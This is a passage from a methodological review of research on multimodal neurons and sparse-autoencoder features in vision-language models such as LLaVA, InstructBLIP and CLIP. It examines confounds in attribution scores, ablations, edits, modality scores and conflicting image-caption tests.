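These units are called "multimodal neurons" because a picture goes in and a related word comes out. A cross-modal unit would have to respond to the same concept in both pictures and text, and this experiment used only pictures as input. GPT-J's weights were fixed before it received any pictures, so the horse unit probably already had some role in processing text. It may respond to mentions of horses, or it may be active wherever a word such as "horses" is likely to come next. Testing GPT-J on sentences about horses, with and without the word "horses", would help distinguish these possibilities.

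Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, used a simpler score on two models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The score relies on the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into logits at the end. The logit for word t is therefore approximately a sum with one term for each feed-forward unit, plus terms for attention and the original input. The term for unit i is

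s = oᵢ × wᵢₜ

where oᵢ is the unit's activation at the last token before the model produces t, and wᵢₜ is the amount by which each point of activation directly raises the logit for t. Pan and colleagues ranked all units by s for each noun in the captions of 1,000 pictures.

This score counts only a unit's direct effect on the output, while the gradient in the earlier score also includes effects that pass through later layers. The two methods can therefore select very different units in the same model. For a photograph of a church, the gradient score's top three units in LLaVA were in layers 24, 9 and 20, and their favored words were unrelated to churches. Pan and colleagues' top three were in layers 31, 34 and 39, and two of them favored "church." Pan and colleagues treat such matches as evidence that their method is better, but their score includes wᵢₜ, which gives an advantage to units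 that favor "church."

Their test of specificity has the same problem. The average score in LLaVA was 2.333 for the ten words each unit favored most and 0.014 for ten random words. Both scores are multiplied by the unit's activation, so the difference comes from the output weights. The test shows that a unit favors some words over others, but it doesn't vary the picture or the prompt.

### Sorting units by where they are active

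Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted neurons in LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL 2.5 by their activations at image and text tokens instead of by their output weights. They rescaled each neuron's activations to a maximum of 10 and set negative values to zero. In each of the neuron's 50 top samples, they counted the image as active if the activation exceeded 2 at more than four image tokens, and the text as active if it exceeded 3 at more than two text tokens. They then labelled each sample visual, text, multi-modal or, if neither part was active, unknown. They took the share of each label among the 50 samples as the probability that the neuron was of that type.

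Most neurons had no clear type. Xu and colleagues report these percentages of neurons with a probability above 80%:

| Model | Visual | Text | Multi-modal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 5.4% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 8.6% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 12.8% |

In both models, the four types together account for only about 31% of all neurons. The shares depend heavily on the method. *NeuPAT* (2026), which sorts neurons to decide which to change in further training, puts about 45% in a shared group that responds strongly to both kinds of input. Some of the difference comes from the 80% cutoff, since *NeuPAT* assigns every neuron to a group. A statement such as "5% of neurons are multimodal" therefore means little without the thresholds.

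In their knowledge-editing study, Fu and colleagues sorted neurons by changing the input instead. They used Pan and colleagues' score to rank neurons for three versions of a question (text alone, a picture without the entity's name, and a picture with it). Theirs is the only one of these methods that compares a unit's role with and without a picture, which makes it the closest to a controlled experiment.

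### Image information at text positions

Xu and colleagues count a neuron as multi-modal only if it is active at both image and text tokens. Attention can carry information about the picture to the text tokens, so only the neuron's activity at the image tokens has a clear source.

Xu and colleagues found that visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers and multi-modal neurons in the later ones. They suggest that the early layers process each modality separately and the later layers combine them. Attention could produce the same pattern without any neuron responding to text, because it can copy more information about the picture into the text positions at each layer. A neuron that responds only to doughnuts in pictures would then look visual if it were in layer 5 and multi-modal if it were in layer 25.

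Xu and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by keeping the description and changing the picture. If the neuron is still active at "doughnuts" when the picture shows zebras, it is responding to the word. They could also block attention from the text positions to the image tokens and check whether the activity at the word disappears. They report neither control.

Schwettmann and colleagues used input that contained only image tokens, so any activity they measured must have come from the picture, but they learned nothing about responses to text. Pan and colleagues read activations at the last token, where the model has already combined information from the picture, the prompt and the part of the caption it has written so far. When they shuffled the image tokens, the ranking of the top units changed little. This shows that these units don't depend on the object's position in the sequence,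 but the same would be true of a unit that responds to text.

Fu and colleagues also measure activity at the last token, but their text-only version of the question has no picture, so any activity in that version must come from text. The two versions with a picture have no equivalent control, such as an unrelated picture of the same size.

### Words in the prompt

If the prompt contains the name of the concept, a unit that responds only to the name will seem to respond to the picture as well. This is unavoidable in Xu and colleagues' data, where every text describes the image beside it. The same problem affects *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), which defines shared neurons as those consistently active both when a text-only model processes text and when a vision-language model processes pictures with text. A neuron that responds only to words in the question would meet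 this definition, because questions about pictures contain words too.

Captioning reduces the problem because the model produces the nouns itself. But each word of the caption becomes input for the words that follow. When LLaVA described "a tree with many branches and leaves", its input already included the word "tree" before it produced "branches", so a unit that scores highly for "branches" may respond to branches in the picture or to the word "tree". Schwettmann and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the first noun.

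Fu and colleagues removed the entity's name from one version of each question. This controls for the name but leaves other relevant words. One of their questions about an Angora rabbit, "What is the country of origin of the rabbit in the photo?", still contains "rabbit" and "country". For both versions that name the breed, with and without the picture, the top-ranked neuron in LLaVA favored words such as "country", "nations" and "USA". This neuron may be more closely related to questions about countries than to Angora rabbits. Asking for the country of origin of a different animal would show whether the neuron is specific to the rabbit, and asking what the rabbit eats would show whether it depends on the question.

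The same example also goes against the general pattern in InstructBLIP, where the neurons for the two versions with a picture overlapped by about 0.93. In LLaVA, the combined question had the same top neuron as the text-only question, not the question that showed the rabbit in a picture without naming it. This is only one example, but it suggests that adding a picture doesn't always make the model use different neurons.

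### How much overlap to expect

Fu and colleagues report that the overlap between text and image neurons in InstructBLIP is 0.018 for the top 50 and 0.022 for the top 1,000. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance and the overlap expected if the model used the same neurons for text and images. InstructBLIP's language model has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 50 would share a fraction of about 0.00014 on average, and two random sets of 1,000 about 0.003. If "overlap" means the fraction shared, the observed values are roughly 130 and 8 times chance.

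Even inputs that share both a concept and a modality don't produce identical sets of top units. Pan and colleagues took five pictures whose captions contained the same noun and found that, for most nouns, all five shared more than 40% of their top 100 units in InstructBLIP and more than 20% in LLaVA. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Fu and colleagues' figures, because Pan and colleagues required a unit to appear in five sets and Fu and colleagues required only two. They still suggest that an overlap of 0.018 is low, and that 1 is the wrong standard to compare it with.

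The best baseline would be the overlap between the neurons found with two wordings of the same text-only question. If rewording alone reduced the overlap to 0.1, most of the difference between text and image neurons would not be due to modality. The result also depends on the model. Text and image neurons overlapped by about 0.3 in Qwen-VL, many times more than in InstructBLIP, so Fu and colleagues' conclusion that models keep separate pathways for each modality is much less convincing for Qwen-VL.

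Overlap also doesn't show whether the model uses the neurons. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* criticizes an earlier study of speech and text models for comparing neurons for the input language across modalities without testing whether the model relies on them.

### The word the model is about to produce

A unit's activity may track the next word the model will output, regardless of what led to that word. In most of these experiments, the word accompanies the concept every time, much as a whisker twitch accompanied every sound in the mouse recordings.

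The score s = oᵢ × wᵢₜ contains no information about where a unit's activation came from. Suppose that a unit raises the logit for "church" by 0.5 for each point of activation, and that its activation is 4 whenever the model is about to write "church". Its score is 2 both when the model describes a photograph of a church and when it answers a typed question about where Christians worship. The score is high in both cases because the unit helps to produce the word.

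Pan and colleagues' comparison across five pictures doesn't remove this confound, because the model had to produce the same noun for all of them. Xu and colleagues' method doesn't use output weights, but it has the same confound. A language model predicts the next token as it processes the current one. LLaVA splits "doughnuts" into four tokens, "d", "ough", "n" and "uts", so a neuron's activity at "d" could be a response to the start of the word or part of the prediction of "ough".

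Fu and colleagues tried to change a fact about the common yellowthroat, a New World warbler, in InstructBLIP or LLaVA. The neuron they found with the text-only question favored "war", "Ward" and "Walker". It helped to produce the first letters of "warbler" but had no evident connection with birds, and editing it didn't reliably change the fact. Another top-ranked neuron, found with a picture and a question about the Angora rabbit, favored "golf", "hole" and "course". It's unclear what that neuron responds to, but it is unlikely to store the breed's origin.

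To control for the output word, researchers can keep the picture the same and ask for a different word, such as the color of the church, or get the same word from an unrelated input. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a version of the first control. They asked three models to identify the emotion in a recording of speech or a photograph of a face, with the options labeled by letters. They changed the order of the options between examples and required the model to answer with only the letter, so an angry face might require "B" in one prompt and "D" in another. Because the model always chose from the same emotions, words in the prompt couldn't distinguish an angry face from a sad one either.

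This separates the emotion from the answer token, but the model probably still has to decide that the face is angry before it can choose the right letter. A neuron may take part in that decision without responding to faces or voices themselves. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, especially for neurons in the later layers. It is harder to exclude because they used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so the emotion in the stimulus always matched the model's decision. Mistakes would help separate the two, as they did in the recordings of patients who misnamed smells. If an angry face makes the model answer "fear", a neuron that responds to what the face shows should behave as it does for anger, while a neuron involved in the decision should behave as it does for fear.

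### When one kind of token has larger activations

A fixed threshold is fair only if activations at image and text tokens have similar baselines and vary by similar amounts. Xu and colleagues' rescaling makes different neurons comparable, but it multiplies all of a neuron's activations by the same number, so activations that are generally larger at image tokens stay larger.

This can cause errors in both directions. Suppose that, after rescaling, a neuron's activation is about 3 at image tokens for every picture and reaches 10 only at the word "violin". It exceeds the image threshold of 2 in every sample, so it counts as multi-modal, although a violin in the picture doesn't change its activation. A second neuron reaches 10 at image tokens that show a violin and 2.5 at the word "violin", but is inactive at all other words. It responds to the concept in both images and text, yet it counts as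 visual because 2.5 is below the text threshold.

The required number of active tokens is another problem. A violin may cover dozens of image tokens, while its name may appear only once or twice in the description. A neuron with an activation of 10 at one word and zero everywhere else would count as unknown, since the text needs at least three active tokens. Xu and colleagues describe unknown neurons as responding weakly to both modalities, but some may be highly selective neurons that respond strongly to very few tokens.

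Using slightly different thresholds for images and text may compensate for part of the difference, but the right correction could vary from neuron to neuron. A better method would measure each neuron's average and spread separately for image tokens in pictures without the concept and text tokens in sentences without it. The response to a violin in each channel would then be its distance from that channel's average, divided by that channel's spread. The recordings from the superior colliculus and the comparison of word images in CLIP required the same kind of baseline correction.

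Fu and colleagues ranked neurons within each prompt type, so if a picture doubled every neuron's activation at the last token, the ranking wouldn't change. But a picture may increase some neurons' activations much more than others', whatever it shows, and those neurons would rise in the ranking for both versions with a picture. This could account for part of the 0.93 overlap.

Zhao and colleagues scored neurons separately for speech and faces instead of comparing raw activations between modalities. Within each modality, they measured how often each neuron's activation was above zero for each emotion, then subtracted the second-highest frequency from the highest. If a neuron is active more often for faces in general, both frequencies include the excess, so the subtraction removes it. They then selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion in each modality. The sets for speech and faces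 overlapped only slightly, but the overlap was usually greater when the emotion was the same.

### What happens when researchers remove or edit the units

Schwettmann and colleagues ablated up to 6,400 of GPT-J's 458,752 feed-forward units. Ablating the highest-scoring units reduced the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average, while ablating the same number of random units from the same layers had little effect.

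This confirms that the units matter for producing the noun. The picture was the only input in their experiment, so it must have activated the units. In a model that receives both a picture and text, the same ablation would not show which input activated them. For example, if the model receives a photograph of a church and a prompt that contains the word, ablating the unit that adds 2 to the logit for "church" lowers the logit by 2 whether the photograph, the word or both activated it, because the ablation removes the unit's output, which is the same in all three cases.

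To find the source, researchers could replace the unit's activation with a more informative value than zero. They would record its activation with the same prompt and a photograph of a bridge, then insert that value while the model processes the photograph of the church. Any change in the output would come from the part of the unit's activity that depends on the picture. They could measure the part that depends on the text by repeating this with the photograph of the church and a different word.

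Editing has the same limitation as ablation. Pan and colleagues changed the output weights of LLaVA's top units for "bird" to favor "cat". The edited model's caption for a photograph of a bird was "a cat walking on the beach". Its caption for a second photograph of a bird also replaced the bird with a cat, but its caption for a river without birds didn't change. Because the edit changes the units' output, it should also affect a text-only answer if the units are active when the model is about to generate "bird". Asking the edited model "What kind of animal is a robin?" would test this.

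Fu and colleagues did test their edits with text alone. They edited the neurons in two stages, one for each modality, and reported the scores after each stage. The first stage is the most informative because only one set of neurons has changed. This table shows how often the model gave the new answer:

| Model | Neurons edited | Text-only question | Question with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text | 88.7% | 60.7% |
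| InstructBLIP | Image | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA | Text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA | Image | 63.9% | 88.5% |

Editing the image neurons changed the answer to text-only questions almost as often as editing the text neurons did. The edit adds an offset to a neuron's output weights, and the offset has an effect only in proportion to the neuron's activation. At least some of the image neurons must therefore be active without a picture, although they didn't rank among the top neurons for the text-only question. They may respond only weakly, because a large offset can compensate for a small activation. But the result is hard to reconcile with two separate pathways, even in InstructBLIP, where the two sets of neurons barely overlapped.

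### Damage to language in general

An ablated unit may also be necessary for producing any text at all. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for the smallest number of neurons whose removal would make a model's output meaningless. They gave LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP pictures of ten kinds of object with the prompt "Describe the object in this image". They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient, then ablated them in order.

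Ablating five feed-forward neurons, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30, destroyed LLaVA's output. The same five neurons had this effect for all ten kinds of object. For pictures of cars, perplexity, which measures how poorly the damaged model predicts the original model's text, rose from 2.26 to about 8,560. Destroying InstructBLIP's output required ablating between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. Ablating the same numbers of random neurons had a negligible effect.

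Lu and colleagues found these neurons using pictures, but the collapsed models also failed on text-only input. A researcher who tested only image captioning could easily have classed the five neurons as visual, since they were highly active when LLaVA processed pictures and the model couldn't describe a picture without them. Comparing them with random neurons wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because most neurons contribute little to any particular output and almost any important neuron would stand out.

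Damage to the image-processing parts of the models had a different effect. Lu and colleagues had to ablate 17% to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's image encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and the text remained fluent. To show that a unit in the language model matters specifically for pictures, an ablation should likewise make descriptions of pictures worse while leaving comparable text-only answers intact. Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters and don't claim to have found the smallest possible sets, so the number five may not apply elsewhere.

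Xu and colleagues' ablation was less severe. When they removed the 14.6% of LLaVA's neurons most likely to be unknown, its accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 54.3%. The unknown neurons are therefore less important than average, but they aren't useless. They report no similar test of the visual and text neurons, which would compare how removing each type affects accuracy on questions about pictures and on questions with text alone.

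Zhao and colleagues' ablations give more specific evidence because they compare each emotion with the others. In Gemma 4, the model with the largest effects, average accuracy on faces was 60.5% before ablation. Ablating the neurons selected with faces for one emotion reduced accuracy on that emotion to 34.7%, while accuracy on the others rose slightly to 63.0%. General damage to the model would have reduced both. The neurons were selected and tested on different examples, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of the examples used for selection.

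They then ablated neurons selected with speech while the model identified faces. Accuracy fell to 42.4% on the matching emotion and was 61.3% on the others. In the reverse test, ablating neurons selected with faces lowered accuracy on the matching emotion in speech from 35.9% to 27.3%. The effects were smaller in the other two models but in the same direction, so some neurons contribute to identifying an emotion in both faces and voices. These neurons may respond to the emotion itself in both modalities, or help the model choose among the emotion categories after separate neurons have processed the face and the voice. Each example presented either a face or a voice, so no trial combined an angry face with a happy voice that required different activity from the same neuron.

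## Sparse features and the modality score, 2025 and 2026

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One CLIP neuron, for example, responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. If a neuron responds to churches in pictures and to tax law in text, it is active in both modalities but doesn't represent a concept the two share. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, give this as a reason to study sparse features instead of neurons.

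A common explanation for such neurons is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. As Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can give each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions, and the concepts rarely interfere because few are present in any one input. Each neuron then contributes to many concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the directions.

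### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The autoencoder receives a vector x of activations from the model and computes

z = Π(xW + b), then x̂ = zD

W and b are learned weights, and Π sets all but the largest values to zero. Each row of D is the direction of one feature, and each number in z is the activation of the corresponding feature. For a picture of a violin, x̂ might be 0.5 times a "violin" direction plus 0.3 times a "wooden" direction, plus a few others. Training adjusts the weights until x̂ is close to x.

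This procedure doesn't require a feature to make sense to people. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, a single-stream model, and asked expert raters to interpret samples of features and neurons. The features were only slightly more interpretable than the neurons.

CLIP's image and text encoders have no neurons in common, so no single neuron can respond to both images and captions. But the encoders' output vectors, called embeddings, are in the same space. If researchers train one sparse autoencoder on both kinds of embedding, the same feature can be active for an image or for a caption.

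### The modality score

The modality score is the share of a feature's activation that comes from images:

modality score = average over images / (average over images + average over captions)

A feature with an average activation of 0.6 over all images and 0.2 over all captions has a score of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the feature is active only for images, and a score of 0 means it is active only for captions.

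A score of 0.5 seems to indicate a cross-modal feature, but at least three kinds of feature have this score:

| Feature | Average, images | Average, captions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of 10 for violins, in 1% of images and 1% of captions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Activation of 10 for pugs in 1% of images and for "umpire" in 1% of captions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Activation of 0.1 for every input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

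Only the violin feature responds to the same concept in both images and text. The numbers are invented, but Liao and colleagues found a real feature that responded to images of pugs and to text containing the word "umpire".

The score also depends on how often each concept appears in the data. Suppose that half of all photographs show the sky but only 5% of captions mention it. A feature that has an activation of 10 for the sky in either one averages 5 over photographs and 0.5 over captions. Its score is 0.91, so it looks like an image feature even though it responds equally to the sky in both.

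In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) compute the image's share of a feature's activation for each image-caption pair, then average the shares. If the image and caption activations are 9 and 1 for one pair and 0.1 and 0.9 for another, the image's shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The modality score for the same data is 0.83, because it gives more weight to the strongly active pair. Neither measure shows whether the image and the caption activated the feature for the same reason.

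They applied their score to the individual dimensions of CLIP's embeddings as well as to sparse features. They called a dimension image-dominant or text-dominant if its score was more than one standard deviation from the average. Because the labels are relative to that average, a "text-dominant" dimension could still be more active for images. Removing 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on an image classification task from 77.6% to 75.0%, but removing 426 random ones lowered it to 75.7%. At best, therefore, the labels identify dimensions that matter slightly more for one modality.

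### Most features favor one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, introduced the modality score and applied it to CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. In all four models, the scores were concentrated near 0 and 1, with a smaller number near 0.5. When they weighted each feature by its energy, meaning its average activation, almost all the weight was on features active for only one modality.

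To check whether these features were reproducible, they trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starting points, then matched the features of each pair of autoencoders to maximize total similarity. The average similarity was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but it was 0.92 for the top 512, which accounted for about 99% of the energy. The split between modalities is therefore reliable for common features such as "red" or "two women", but the score for a rare feature, such as one for yaks, could easily change if the autoencoder were retrained.

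The proportion of images in the training data doesn't explain the split either. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied it from five images per caption to one image per five captions. This changed how many image and text features the autoencoder learned, but the features with the most energy stayed much the same.

A likelier cause is the modality gap. CLIP's image embeddings occupy one narrow region of the shared space and its text embeddings another, even though CLIP is trained to place matching images and captions close together. The embeddings of two unrelated images are typically more similar than those of an image and a caption. Some features might therefore represent only which region an embedding is in.

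To test this, they used each feature's direction to classify embeddings as images or captions. Many of the features with the most energy did this almost perfectly, so their directions are closely related to the gap. But many others had close to the 50% accuracy expected by chance, even though most features were active for only one modality.

The autoencoder's cutoff can explain this. Suppose a picture of a violin has a value of 0.34 along a feature's direction, the caption "violin" has 0.30, and most other inputs are near zero. The direction doesn't distinguish images from captions in general. But if the autoencoder keeps only values above 0.32, the feature is active for the picture and not for the caption, so its modality score is 1. Some of the cat neurons were misleading in the same way, because a sound affected them without making them fire. Researchers can check for this by reading each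 feature's value before the cutoff.

### Pairs of features and the bridge score

If most features respond to one modality, CLIP must match pictures with captions through different features. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for these with the bridge score. For an image feature i and a text feature j, it is

bridge score = average of (zᵢ for the image × zⱼ for its caption) × cosine of their directions

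The average is over matching image-caption pairs. For example, if an image feature has an activation of 2 for the 1% of pictures that show bananas and 0 for the rest, and a text feature has an activation of 3 for the banana captions, the average product is 0.01 × 2 × 3 = 0.06. If the cosine between the two features' directions is 0.5, the bridge score is 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03. In CLIP, the score linked a text feature for "banana" to several image features, including ones for bananas on a table, in someone's hand and cut up.

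But the bridge score isn't adjusted for how often each feature is active. Suppose two unrelated features each have an activation of 1 in a random half of the pairs. The average product of their activations is 0.25, so with a cosine of only 0.2, their bridge score is 0.05, higher than that of the two banana features. A correlation would correct for this, since it would be zero for the unrelated features.

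### Whether the split belongs to the model

Costa and colleagues argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders miss features that the two modalities share. Their alternative uses matching pursuit, which finds the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder.

A simplified example shows why this could matter. Suppose that images are shifted by 3 along a modality direction m, and captions are shifted by 3 in the opposite direction. Both contain the same violin direction v, which has length 1 and overlaps slightly with m (cosine 0.3).

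The value measured directly along v is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 for the picture and 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1 for the caption, so the violin looks like an image feature. Matching pursuit subtracts the modality component first, which leaves the same remainder for the picture and the caption, with a value of 0.91 along v. An ordinary autoencoder can also correct for some of this overlap, because its encoder weights need not match the feature's direction, but it has to do so for all features in a single step.

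On CLIP embeddings of COCO, ordinary autoencoders again produced scores near 0 and 1, while matching pursuit produced a flatter distribution with many intermediate scores. Costa and colleagues report similar results for SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They conclude that the new features are genuinely multimodal, but intermediate scores aren't enough to show this, because the pug-and-umpire feature would have one too. Someone would also have to check whether each feature's images and captions are about the same thing.

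Lee, Kwon and colleagues (*Same Concept, Different Directions*, 2026) attribute the split to the model. They trained separate autoencoders on the image and text embeddings of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, then looked for image and text features that were active for the same image-text pairs. Even the most strongly correlated features usually pointed in different directions. For baseball, the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58.

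If the directions differ this much, an autoencoder reconstructs embeddings better with separate features. A single direction halfway between two directions whose cosine is ρ loses a fraction (1 − ρ) / 2 of the squared length of each. For baseball, that is 21%, whereas two separate features lose nothing. The autoencoder would therefore split the concept even if it could easily find shared features.

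Some of the difference in direction may come from the autoencoders, since two trained on the same embeddings can learn different directions for the same feature. Training two autoencoders on separate halves of the images and comparing their baseball features would show how much the directions differ without a change of modality.

Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that if there is any modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions for images and text. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, but captions leave things out. If a photograph shows a violin on a red sofa and the caption is "a violin", the two embeddings will differ because of the sofa, even if the violin direction is identical in both.

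They propose training the two autoencoders separately and then pairing features whose activations are correlated. This method ranked the correct caption for an image first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single shared autoencoder. Adding a training term that favors shared features raised the shared autoencoder's figure to 7.1% at best and made its reconstructions worse. However, that version classified images slightly more accurately, at 26.6% against 25.1%.

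Rajaram and colleagues found evidence in LLaVA-NeXT that doesn't depend on an autoencoder. They computed the average difference between the model's activations for images of two classes and added it at the image tokens of other pictures. This changed the model's descriptions in the expected way. For example, shifting a picture of hay bales toward "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. Directions computed from text worked no better than random ones. This supports the view that the modalities use different directions, although they also suggest that text directions appear mainly in later layers, where the model no longer uses the image tokens.

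The two explanations of the split can both be partly right. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.58, each can be the sum of a shared part of length 0.76 and a modality-specific part of length 0.65. An autoencoder can represent them with one image feature and one text feature, or with one shared feature and two modality-specific ones. The directions come from the model, but whether a concept gets a shared feature depends partly on the autoencoder.

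### Whether a feature's images and text match

Liao and colleagues checked directly whether features represent the same concept in images and text. They trained autoencoders on image and text tokens from four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each feature, they used one model to describe the image regions that activated it, and a language model to write separate summaries of those descriptions and of the activating text. They then used the language model to judge whether the two summaries agreed.

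In layer 5, 77.2% of the features from an ordinary autoencoder that the language model could summarize had a recognizable concept in both channels. The two concepts agreed for only 29.4% of these features. Some of the mismatches may be mistakes by the models that wrote and compared the summaries, but the result shows that activity in both channels is, by itself, weak evidence that a feature represents the same concept in each.

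The structured autoencoder is meant to produce more consistent features. It groups neighboring image patches that attend to each other, then penalizes features active across many groups. In the table, "multi-modal" features are those with a recognizable concept in both channels. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

| Layer | Agreement among multi-modal features, ordinary | Agreement among multi-modal features, structured | Agreement as share of all features, ordinary | Agreement as share of all features, structured |
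|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.4% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 32.2% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 30.8% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

The structured autoencoder increases agreement among multi-modal features in every layer but has fewer such features. In three of the four layers, a smaller share of its features represents the same concept in both channels. It may be better at removing accidental overlaps than at finding shared concepts.

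### What a crossed pair would add

All of these scores come from separate images and captions, or from pairs that match. CLIP and SigLIP can't be tested with a crossed pair, such as a picture of a violin with the caption "drum", because each encoder receives only one modality. Adding the two embeddings before giving them to the autoencoder wouldn't help, because CLIP never combined the two and any interaction would come from the autoencoder.

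Controlled stimuli are still useful for these models. Comparing a feature's activation for pictures of violins and drums, and then for captions that mention each, would show whether it responds to the same concept in pictures and text. This test would expose the pug-and-umpire feature and the feature that is always active. It couldn't show how a feature combines a picture and a caption, because these models never combine them.

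In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, researchers can answer that question by using a crossed pair to measure the effect of each channel and their interaction. This can also show where a feature's activity comes from. Rajaram and colleagues found that raters judged more features to be multimodal in later layers. They also found that information about the picture moves into the text tokens in the early and middle layers, so some of the features judged multimodal may respond only to the picture, as with the neurons in LLaVA's later layers.

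Before running a crossed test of sparse features, researchers should also measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs mismatched pairs, which differ from the matching images and text it was trained on. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-NeXT's activations at all tokens with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images fell almost to chance. They attribute this to the difference between those questions and the captions used to train the autoencoder.

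## Image against prompt: conflict between the two input channels, 2025 and 2026

A single-stream model can receive a photograph of a dog with the typed caption "A photo of a cat". The two input channels then conflict, which doesn't happen when the misleading word is written in the picture. Since 2025, researchers have given models many such pairs and asked about either the image or the text. They have mostly measured the models' answers and the effects of attention heads, not the activations of single units. However, a test of a single unit needs the same kind of stimuli.

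### One pair, two questions

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, built conflicting image-caption pairs from five collections of labeled images. Four contain ordinary objects and animals (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC), and one contains birds labeled by their main color (CUB-Color). Each image got a caption with a wrong label, drawn at random from the other labels in its collection. The prompt included a question such as "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?" and five possible answers, among them the image's label and the caption's.

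The models tested were LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with about 7 billion parameters. The comparison inputs were matching image-caption pairs, images without captions, and captions without images.

Conflict lowered accuracy for almost every model and collection. Most wrong answers were the label from the other channel, so the errors usually came from using the wrong source rather than from guessing. Matching pairs often gave higher accuracy than the image or caption alone.

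The models didn't all favor the same channel. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when the question was about the caption than when it was about the image. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced on Pascal VOC, scoring 91.7% for images and 86.0% for captions, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 31.4% for images and 98.4% for captions. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they may have provided weaker evidence.

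### What changing the question separates

Suppose a unit is highly active when a model is given a picture of a dog captioned "cat" and correctly answers "dog" to a question about the picture. The unit may carry information about the picture, or it may help produce the answer "dog" wherever that answer comes from. Asking about the caption instead separates these possibilities, because the picture stays the same and the correct answer becomes "cat".

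The table shows what four kinds of unit would do if the model always answered correctly:

| What the unit responds to | Dog picture, "cat", asked about image | Dog picture, "cat", asked about caption | Cat picture, "dog", asked about image | Cat picture, "dog", asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog in the picture | high | high | low | low |
| "Dog" in the caption | low | low | high | high |
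| The answer "dog" | high | low | low | high |
| Any question about the image | high | low | high | low |

If the researchers asked only about images, a unit that responds to a dog in the picture and a unit that responds to the answer "dog" would have identical activations whenever the answer was correct. Wrong answers would also help separate the two units, as with the emotion neurons.

If the stimuli include only two animals, cats and dogs, and the caption never matches the picture, a dog picture always comes with the caption "cat". A unit that responds to "cat" in the caption would then look just like one that responds to a dog in the picture. Using more classes largely solves this. Pascal VOC has 20, so a dog picture can be paired with any of 19 wrong captions.

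The prompt's list of possible answers includes both labels, so the word "dog" appears in the text even when the caption says "cat". A unit that responds to that word anywhere in the text could be active in all four conditions, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it ignores text. This problem matters less for measuring the model's answers, which is what Hua and colleagues designed the prompts to do.

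### Reading the conflict from internal states

To find out why the models made mistakes, Hua and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal state. On Pascal VOC, the probes recovered both the image's label and the caption's label with high accuracy after the early layers, whichever one the question was about. The models' internal states therefore still contained the information missing from their wrong answers.

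Another probe classified pairs as matching or conflicting. Its accuracy rose through the network to nearly 100% in the final layers, peaking later than that of the probes for the separate labels. It also worked on pairs of labels that it hadn't seen in training, especially in the middle layers. But when only one of the two labels was new, it was wrong every time in the earliest layers. All of these pairs were conflicting, and Hua and colleagues suspect that the probe was biased toward classifying them as matching. High accuracy on a balanced set of familiar labels is therefore not enough to show that an early layer represents whether the two inputs agree.

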